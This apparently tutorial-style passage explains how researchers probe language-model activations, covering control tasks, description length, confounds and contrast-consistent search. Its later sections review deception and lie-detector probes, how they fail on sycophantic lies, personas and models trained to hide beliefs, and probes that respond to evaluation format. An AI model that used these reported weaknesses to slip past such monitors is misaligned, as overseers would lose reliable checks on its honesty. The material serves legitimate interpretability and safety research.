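Li, Cotterell and Sachan wanted to do without a separate probe. They gave GPT-2 the sentence and the word in question and had it predict the tag as the next token. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix, 200 artificial tokens placed before the input to steer the model towards the task. They compared this method with ordinary probes, using a control task and a fully reset GPT-2.

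| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Reset GPT-2, real tags | Reset GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two checks contradict each other about how much the prefix learns by itself. On the reset network, it did barely better than always giving the most common tag, which is right 12.6% of the time, so it seems to learn the least. But it also has the lowest selectivity, which should mean it learns the most.

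Li, Cotterell and Sachan blame the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task's random tags. All three methods did worse on these tags after the reset, with the prefix falling from 74.5% to 7.7%. Although the network doesn't contain the random tags, it does contain each word's identity, which is easier to read from some networks than from others. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

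This is right, and Hewitt and Liang relied on the same fact when they compared ELMo's layers, but it limits what selectivity can show. A difference in control accuracy reflects the probes when both read the same activations, but when one probe reads two sets of activations, it mostly reflects how easily the probe can identify the words in each. The prefix fits neither case well because it doesn't read fixed activations. It changes the computation inside GPT-2 and can draw on everything the model has learned, including how to recall an arbitrary word.

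### Controls for position in a chain of thought

A control task has to match the shortcut that the probe might take, which isn't always word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas used probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of thought would help the model answer directly. Early activations in a chain recover the right answer more often than late ones, so a probe could work out an activation's position in the chain and predict the usual success rate at that point.

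They trained two control probes for each real one. For the first, they assigned each position a random label, so every activation at the 40th token, for example, got the same label. They kept the overall share of "recovering" labels unchanged. A probe can solve this task only by working out the position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. This preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded there. The best a probe can do on this task is predict each position's success rate.

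| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The shuffled labels are the most direct test of whether the probe learned the task by itself. In Llama, knowing each position's success rate raises the score about 0.05 above guessing, while the real probe scores 0.34 above guessing. When the labels are random and depend only on position, a probe can read position fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 in Llama on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

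With shuffled labels as the control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at these two layers. The weakest was again Qwen's probe on questions about causes, at 0.042, and its selectivity against the random labels was slightly negative. These controls cover only position. A probe could still use some other feature of the text that correlates with the label, and detecting that requires a different check.

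### Measuring how much data the probe needs

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how hard that accuracy was to achieve. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed a measure that includes this difficulty, called description length. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The description length is the length of that message, which is shorter when the activations make the labels easier to predict.

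Voita and Titov gave two ways to calculate the number of bits needed to send the labels. The first counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and its remaining errors. In the second, the online code, the probe is never sent. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe, which takes one bit per label if there are two equally likely classes. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, using −log₂ p bits for a label the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent.

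For example, suppose there are 16 labels in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8, and two properties, A and B. For simplicity, we assume that the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Labels already sent | Property A: probability, cost | Property B: probability, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labels | 0 | 0.50, 2.0 bits | 0.50, 2.0 bits |
| 2 labels | 2 | 0.80, 0.6 bits | 0.50, 2.0 bits |
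| 4 labels | 4 | 0.90, 0.6 bits | 0.60, 2.9 bits |
| 8 labels | 8 | 0.95, 0.6 bits | 0.80, 2.6 bits |
| Total | | 3.8 bits | 9.5 bits |

Without the activations, encoding either set of labels would take 16 bits. If the probes for A and B are equally accurate once trained on all 16 labels, comparing their accuracy would show no difference between the properties. The online code for B is more than twice as long as the code for A, because B's probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

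The online code penalises memorising. A table of words and tags helps only with words already in it, so a probe that memorises keeps adding to the code length as new words appear, until late in the data. If the network itself uses a direction for nouns, the probe can apply it to new nouns after a few examples. Zhang and Bowman had seen the same effect when they cut the training data, but the online code adds up the whole learning curve, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one training size. Barez and colleagues summarise the change as asking how easily a probe can extract the property, rather than whether it can.

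Researchers still need to compare a description length with a baseline, such as the same calculation on an untrained network or with random tags. The result also depends on the type of probe and on how they divide the data into blocks. A feature that merely correlates with the label can give just as short a description length as the property itself.

### Comparing probes trained on separate halves

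Another check is to examine the probe's mistakes. Suppose a model reads a list of coins dropped into a jar, and a probe trained to predict the number of coins outputs four when there are three. The model may have miscounted, in which case the activation encodes four. Or the activation may not encode the count at all, and the probe's output is only a guess. The probe can assign a high probability to four in either case, so that probability doesn't show which one happened.

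The researcher can split the training examples in half, train a probe on each half, and compare the two probes' predictions on the examples that the original probe got wrong. If the activation encodes a specific wrong number, both probes should predict it. If it encodes no number, each probe's prediction depends on chance features of its own training data. With six equally likely predictions, two such probes would agree about one time in six.

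The halves must not overlap, or shared data will account for part of the similarity between the probes' weights. This happened when Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe, because any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions. Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report how stable their results are across random seeds and data splits.

Two probes trained on separate halves of the data can agree even if each learned the task by itself. If a word has the same random tag in both halves, the probes can learn it independently and agree perfectly, so this check doesn't replace a control task. They may also agree because both tend to predict the same common label. Disagreement doesn't show that the network lacks the property, because each probe has only half the data, and the property may be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

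### Whether a representation can add information

All these checks rest on the assumption that extracting a property differs from learning to compute it, which Pimentel and colleagues challenged in 2020. By the data processing inequality, activations that a network computes from a text can't hold more information about the parts of speech than the text does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations hold exactly as much, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them and analyse it. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. So we can't tell what a network has learned by measuring how much information its activations hold.

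Pimentel and colleagues drew a practical conclusion that goes against the usual advice. The mutual information between labels and activations is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe's loss on new data gives an estimate from below:

`information ≥ uncertainty about the label − average loss of the probe`

A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter estimate of how much information is there, so anyone who wants that estimate should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Restricting the probe to a linear one only makes the estimate worse.

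As a statement about mutual information, this is correct. But mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability to compute, and by that measure an encrypted message contains as much as the plain text. In the same year, Xu and colleagues defined a quantity that takes the reader's limits into account. The researcher first picks a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information is then

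`lowest loss without the activation − lowest loss with the activation`

where both minima range over that family only. If the family includes every possible function, this equals mutual information. With a narrower family, a layer can increase the usable information by putting what it receives into a more convenient form.

Suppose two features, a and b, are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let the label be their exclusive-or (a XOR b), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the activation is (a, b), it determines the label completely, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But a logistic probe can do no better than give both labels a probability of one half every time. Its loss is 1 bit with or without the activation, so the usable information is zero. Suppose the next layer adds a third number, the product ab. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but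 a linear probe can now predict the label perfectly, so the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1.

The reply leaves the choice of probe family to the researcher. One reason to prefer linear probes is that each part of a transformer layer begins by multiplying the rescaled activation by a matrix. A linear probe can therefore read roughly what the next layer can read in one step, though that layer may not read it.

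### Decoding a property the network had no reason to compute

The exclusive-or also shows how much a linear probe can decode beyond the features a network seems to need. The four combinations of a and b form a square, and each value of the exclusive-or occupies two opposite corners, as each disc colour did in the Othello example. This labelling and its reverse are the two that Cover's formula leaves out when it gives 14 of 16. A straight line can get at most three corners right, for instance by predicting 1 whenever either feature is present, so the baseline for decoding an exclusive-or is 75% rather than 50%.

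Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that language models which represent two features linearly often represent their exclusive-or linearly as well, even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute this and ended up agreeing. He gave Llama-2-13B statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and included negated versions with the word "not". He then trained a linear probe to predict whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for that information, yet the probe was almost perfectly accurate on held-out statements, and so were probes for the other combinations he tried.

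There were about 2,400 training statements, and the model's activations have 5,120 entries, so by Cover's count a linear probe could have fitted any labelling of the training set. Only the held-out score therefore counts as evidence. Marks also ran the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. A probe could still detect "Alice" and "not" there, since those words remain in the input, but it could not predict their exclusive-or better than the 75% baseline. High dimension and a random network were therefore not enough for a probe to learn the exclusive-or.

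Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%. This can happen with any small dataset, because the training and test sets can be biased in opposite directions. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them are true, and eight of the ten go into the training set. If those eight include all five true ones, the probe learns that "India" suggests a true statement, but the two left for the test set are both false. Marks repeated the test with 10,000 inputs of another kind to check that such scores don't occur in larger datasets.

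In the replies to the post, one reader proposed that the two features interfere with each other. If the same attention head brings in both, the network may record each one slightly differently when the other is present. A very small difference can be enough. Suppose that the activation has a third entry, equal to 0.1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise:

| a, b | Activation | a XOR b | Score: x + y − 20z − 0.5 |
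|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1, 0.1) | 0 | −0.5 |

The score is positive exactly when the exclusive-or is 1. This is possible because the four points no longer lie in one plane, and a linear boundary in three dimensions can produce any labelling of four such points. The large weight on the third entry also magnifies its noise, so a probe that relies on that one entry works only if the noise is much smaller than 0.1. But a probe on thousands of entries can average many small deviations. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 400 of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.005.

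Other readers thought the exclusive-or might come from useful computation. A model that recognises Michael Jordan has to detect the first name (a) and the last name (b) together, and once it stores "a and b" along its own direction, a probe can compute the exclusive-or as a + b − 2(a and b). Another suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations in advance because it isn't yet clear which ones later layers will use. The discussion didn't settle which explanation is right.

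The effect is also not universal. One reader tested a different model on Amazon reviews, with the "Alice" prefix and the review's sentiment as the two features. Probes found each feature with over 90% accuracy but got no higher than 75% on the exclusive-or, a result the reader reported as tentative. Another reader found that in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer of one training checkpoint. Othello-GPT may be another exception, since a disc's colour is also an exclusive-or and linear probes mostly failed to read it.

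One reply showed that decoding every exclusive-or of N features, including combinations of three or more, takes at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than Llama-2-13B has, so a model of that size can make many of these combinations readable but not all of them.

Extra readable combinations can also make a probe fail on new data. Code each feature as +1 or −1, and suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data where b is always −1. In those data, a and a XOR b are the same label, so the probe learns a mixture of the two directions. When b changes to +1, the exclusive-or reverses its sign. If the network writes a with strength s and the exclusive-or with strength r, along perpendicular directions, the difference of class means gives a score proportional to

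`a(s² + r²)` when b is −1, and `a(s² − r²)` when b is +1.

With equal strengths, the second score is zero and the probe is useless on the new data. If a is twice as strong, the score only shrinks from 5 to 3, and the probe still classifies every example correctly. Shah expected something like this because he thought models represent basic features more strongly than incidental combinations. Marks' data fit that view, since "Alice" and "not" accounted for much more of the variation in the activations than their exclusive-or did.

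A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:". A probe trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it. In the second case, the exclusive-or of truth and "not" corresponds to whether the city named in the statement is in the country named, which a model has good reason to represent strongly.

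## Checking whether the probe follows a correlated feature

A probe can be simple, selective and accurate on new data, yet detect a property that is only correlated with the intended one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise complaints among 200 letters to a company, half of which are complaints. Of the 100 complaints, 90 are long, compared with 10 of the 100 other letters. A probe that detects only length and labels every long letter a complaint will be right about 180 letters, or 90%. It will do about as well on new letters from the same source. If the researcher balances the test set so that long letters are equally common in both classes, the probe's accuracy will fall to 50%.

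Length is a confound here because it correlates with the label in the data and the probe can read it instead. Keeping the probe linear doesn't prevent this, because a single direction in the activations may encode length. A control task doesn't detect it either. If the researcher labels each letter at random, length no longer predicts the label, so the probe scores about 50% on new letters and its selectivity is 40 points. That rules out memorising, but the probe trained on the real labels is still reading length.

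A quick first check is to score the probe on the exceptions in the data. Ten complaints are short and ten of the other letters are long, so a probe that uses only length gets all 20 wrong. Its overall accuracy can still be high because the exceptions are rare.

### A perfect score on three datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a confound of this kind in research on reasoning. They probed Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, for three kinds of reasoning: deductive (applying rules), inductive (generalising from patterns) and abductive (choosing the best explanation). As is usual in such studies, they took each kind from a different benchmark, using 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0, ARC-Challenge and αNLI. At layer 32, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

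In these data, the labels "deductive" and "from LogiQA" apply to the same questions. The benchmarks also differ in subject, vocabulary and layout. LogiQA and ARC questions have four answer options, while αNLI questions have two. The probe might therefore have detected the kind of reasoning or only the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues recommend training a second probe to predict the source of each question and reporting both accuracies. Here the second probe necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels were identical. The comparison is more informative when each source contains several kinds of question.

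### Classifying the text alone

The easiest check is to train a classifier directly on the text, without using the network. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that few other texts contain. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a set of nine tasks about models' written reasoning, includes both a TF-IDF classifier and linear probes among its methods.

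If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network worked out anything beyond the wording, though the network may still represent the property. If the text classifier does much worse, word counts don't explain the probe's score, although word order or layout might.

A researcher can also test one suspected feature at a time. In the reasoning data, a question with two options is always abductive, and a question with four is equally likely to be deductive or inductive. A classifier given only the number of options can therefore get 67% right. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% for theirs and take this as confirmation that the number of options reveals the type of reasoning. But a classifier that always gives the same answer would also get 33.3%, so theirs probably hadn't learned the rule.

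Another version of this check removes the most predictive words and tests the probe again. *The Illusion of Intent* did this for probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents, and their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the probes were now ranking most malicious requests below the harmless ones. They depended heavily on the removed words, but the edited requests must still have differed in some way that pushed the scores in the opposite direction. The result doesn't show that the activations contain no information about intent.

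### Probing the embedding layer

At the embedding layer, before any attention, each token's vector depends only on that token. A probe on the average of these vectors can detect which words a text contains but not how they fit together. If this probe scores as well as one on a middle layer, the words alone can explain the middle-layer score. If it scores much worse, the middle-layer probe relies on something the network computed from the words, but that could still be a confound, such as the layout of the question.

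This check is useless if the probe reads only the last token. Every prompt in the reasoning experiment ended with the same words, so the embedding at that position was identical for all 750 questions and no probe on it could have beaten chance. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose with depth. This pattern could come either from the network gradually working out what kind of reasoning a question requires or from attention carrying information about the benchmark's format to the end of the prompt.

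### Minimal pairs and balanced designs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in the property and in as little else as possible. Villuri and colleagues made such pairs by turning valid conclusions into invalid ones with a single change of meaning. Length and topic then can't predict the label, but the change itself can. If a researcher made every invalid conclusion by adding "not", a probe could succeed by detecting that word. The researcher has to make some conclusions invalid by adding "not" and others by removing it, so that the word is equally common in both classes.

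Where pairs are impractical, a researcher can vary the property and the confound independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* did this for probes meant to show whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Most benchmark prompts have a rigid structure, while real users write freely, so a probe can separate the two by format. The paper used rewritten prompts and a two-by-two design that partly separates format from context. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format and failed on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues tested their probes on benchmark prompts and real conversations, so those probes may also follow format.

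Both designs deal only with confounds the researcher has thought of. Sahoo and colleagues removed the most obvious one by keeping only questions with four options. The probe was still nearly perfect, but LogiQA passages and ARC science questions also differ in vocabulary and subject, so this result didn't establish which difference the probe was detecting.

### Regressing out a known confound

If the data can't be balanced, a researcher can subtract the part of each activation that the confound predicts. A regression predicts the activation h from the list of confounds f, and the researcher trains the probe on the remainder:

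`r = h − (prediction of h from f)`

Sahoo and colleagues put the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response into f. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, and chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

This regression would have produced the same result even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. Each benchmark corresponds to one kind of reasoning, so regressing out the benchmark subtracts the class mean from each activation, leaving the three classes with practically the same mean. If classes are equally large and have identical means, a logistic probe's loss is lowest when all its weights are zero, so it performs at chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, which excludes the benchmark from the regression, to future work.

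The study's other tests weakly support the same conclusion. One compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind of reasoning. The best match was the intended kind in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% for guessing. The test measured how similar the activations were to hand-written descriptions, which could miss real differences. Another test steered the model from one kind of reasoning towards another on at most 15 questions that it had got wrong. It then answered 40% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions, and five of those did at least as well as the chosen direction. The perfect probe score is therefore no evidence that the model has separate kinds of reasoning, but the study doesn't show that it lacks them.

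A confound that only partly overlaps with the label also takes some of the signal with it. Suppose one entry of the activation is +1 for complaints and −1 for other letters, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Length has no effect on it. A probe on this entry is right 84% of the time. In the unbalanced data, however, most long letters are complaints, so the regression predicts 0.8 for a long letter and −0.8 for a short one. Subtracting the prediction gives these averages:

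| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Other letter | −1.8 | −0.2 |

Most complaints are long and most other letters are short, so most of the data now lies close to zero. Accuracy falls to 62%, even though the probe never relied on length. Balancing the letters avoids this drop.

### Testing on new topics and formats

A confound in the training data may be absent from other data, so researchers also test probes on new material. This test can miss a confound that the new material shares. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model to tell lies from honest answers, using 12 facts from each of three subjects: geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. But in all three subjects, every prompt for a lie used the same role-play template, which began "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest prompts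 were short, direct questions. As *Rift* points out, the probe may have detected the template rather than the lie. A stricter test would train the probe on one way of eliciting lies and test it on another.

*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* trained probes on each of three deception datasets in five models, then tested them on the other two. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

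A network may have a general representation of the property even if the probe fails to transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that training on a narrow dataset may not find a general direction even when one exists. If a general direction and a dataset-specific one predict the labels equally well, the probe will usually learn a mixture of both.

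### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth has more confounds than most properties. True statements are more common in writing than false ones, more people believe them, and a model trained to be helpful is more likely to produce them. A probe for truth could score well by following any of these features instead.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one of the earliest truth probes, by Azaria and Mitchell, and tested it on LLaMA 30B. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, trained on the activations of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann left one subject out of the training data and tested the probe on that subject, then on negated versions of the same kind of statement, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

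| Subject left out | Accuracy on original statements | Accuracy on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% to 83% | 37% to 41% |
| Companies | 72% to 77% | 43% to 56% |

The ranges cover three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%, and five of the six results were below that. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because adding "not" reverses the right answer. The actual probes scored higher than that. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

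Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation in which the model does represent truth. They modelled each activation as

`h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P`

Here μ is the mean for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. True statements lie further along t_G than false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. Along t_P, true statements lie further than false ones when the statements are affirmative, and this order reverses when they are negated.

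To see why a probe can then score below chance, ignore μ and let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5):

| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 1.5) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

Suppose a network represents each statement as (τ, 1.5τp), where τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 1.5) and misclassifies every negated statement. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the probe learns (1, 0) and classifies both kinds correctly, whether true or false. The correlated feature here is τp, the exclusive-or of truth and negation, which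 also made Marks's truth probes transfer poorly.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from statements on six topics and their negations. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both types with an AUROC of 0.98. They found the same two-dimensional structure in models from several companies. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but not about other topics. A feature specific to cities also correlated with truth in that dataset, and a probe trained on cities alone would have picked it up. They used equal numbers of statements on each topic to reduce this problem.

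They then tested their classifier on lies that the model itself produced in 26 role-play scenarios. In one, an estate agent knows of a hidden termite problem and has a sales target to meet. Each scenario also had a version without a reason to lie.

| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-played answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on t_G | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of class means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
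| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |

Logistic regression was best on statements resembling its training data and worst on the role-plays, so a comparison on held-out facts alone would have favoured the wrong method. The role-play sample was small. The first author sorted 208 answers by hand, and the test included only the 104 that were clearly honest or clearly lies. Ambiguous answers may be harder for a detector to classify.

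### Looking for truth without labels

Every method so far needs labels, and a researcher can label only what people already know to be true. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). They record the activations for both and rescale each group separately to remove the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No". A linear probe then assigns a probability p to each text, and training minimises

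`[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²`

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term favors confident probabilities, because without it a probe could satisfy the first by assigning one half to every statement. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than the model's knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

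Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss under contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the question paired with the answers "yes" and "no", and set the probe's outputs to p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities always add up to one, and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

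The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training will find a probe that does. A probe that satisfies the loss with an irrelevant feature has to flip its output between the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question, so the activations must encode the exclusive-or of the feature and the answer along some direction. Marks's experiments suggest that they often do.

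Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can follow a feature other than the one it was meant to find. They tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that asked it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS now predicted the sentiment no better than chance. In a substantial number of 50 training runs, each from a different random starting point, it separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also found the added word.

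In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, which was assigned at random. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The main components of the activations still showed the sentiment, but less prominently. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues expect other unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text believes.

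CCS also did worse than the supervised methods in Bürger and colleagues' tests, scoring 85% on unseen topics and 73% on role-played answers. Labels let a researcher build a dataset in which a known confound and the label disagree, though they don't remove confounds by themselves.

### Deception probes and their confounds

A monitor for deployed models has to judge the model's own answers, so it needs different training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds. One probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest, using its activations on the same true scientific statements after each instruction. A role-play probe learned from scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. A self-description probe used the difference between the activations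 for "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?"

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, re-tested these three probes and five others from earlier work. They gave models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter, and asked each about 100 yes/no questions. They also collected the models' answers as an ordinary helpful assistant. A detector should score the assistant's true answers as more honest than the persona's false ones.

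In the answers as first collected, the system prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. Three further tests set truth against a suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** Worked examples reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
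- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that the character privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't say whether the character will voice it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

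| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Self-description (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
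| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Facts plus forced wrong answers (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44 once both answers followed the same prompt. The probe had apparently been detecting the instruction, the only thing that differed between its two training classes. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt kept its score, because its paired training data had removed this confound. The data still left compliance as a confound, since on the compliance test the probe almost always rated the wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than the right answer in the wrong brackets.

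Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple true and false facts, plus examples in which the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer was unlikely and violated the instructions. As they acknowledge, the probe's perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, because its training data broke the same correlations as the tests. The persona results are better evidence, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all three models they tested. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

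The persona test has an ambiguity that the compliance test doesn't: whether the older probes failed it depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues measure honesty against what the default assistant would say, because a user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a part. But a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a probe for deceptive intent could reasonably give it a low score.

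### Evidence that lie detectors generalise

Ying and colleagues, also working with Llama 3.3 70B, built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading. But the probes largely failed on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They also failed when false answers were expected because the user had asked for them.

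A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But if one kind of lie lay along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), a probe with w = (1, 1) would detect both without the model having any shared direction. Their stronger evidence comes from removing directions one at a time, which revealed several perpendicular directions that each worked across all the datasets and others that worked for only one kind of truth. The general directions came from training on every dataset, so this doesn't show that they would work on a new kind of lie.

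Chat training may be part of the reason the probes fail on sycophantic lies. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model, which has had no chat training, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

More flexible detectors have shown the same limits. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights in Gemma 3 models so that the models would report whether they had just lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and combining more datasets didn't help. Detectors transferred best between superficially similar settings. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when a second model reviewed candidate lies with full information. Some of the apparent lies were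 probably confusion, and a detector trained on them may learn to recognise the setting rather than lying.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie*, tested four detectors, including one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, when prompts told or pressured 31 models to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The researchers also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked the models' written reasoning for those beliefs. On these models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The prompts in the first test may have given the detectors cues that are absent when lying is trained in. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors can't yet support confident claims about whether a model is lying, but may be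 useful alongside other methods.

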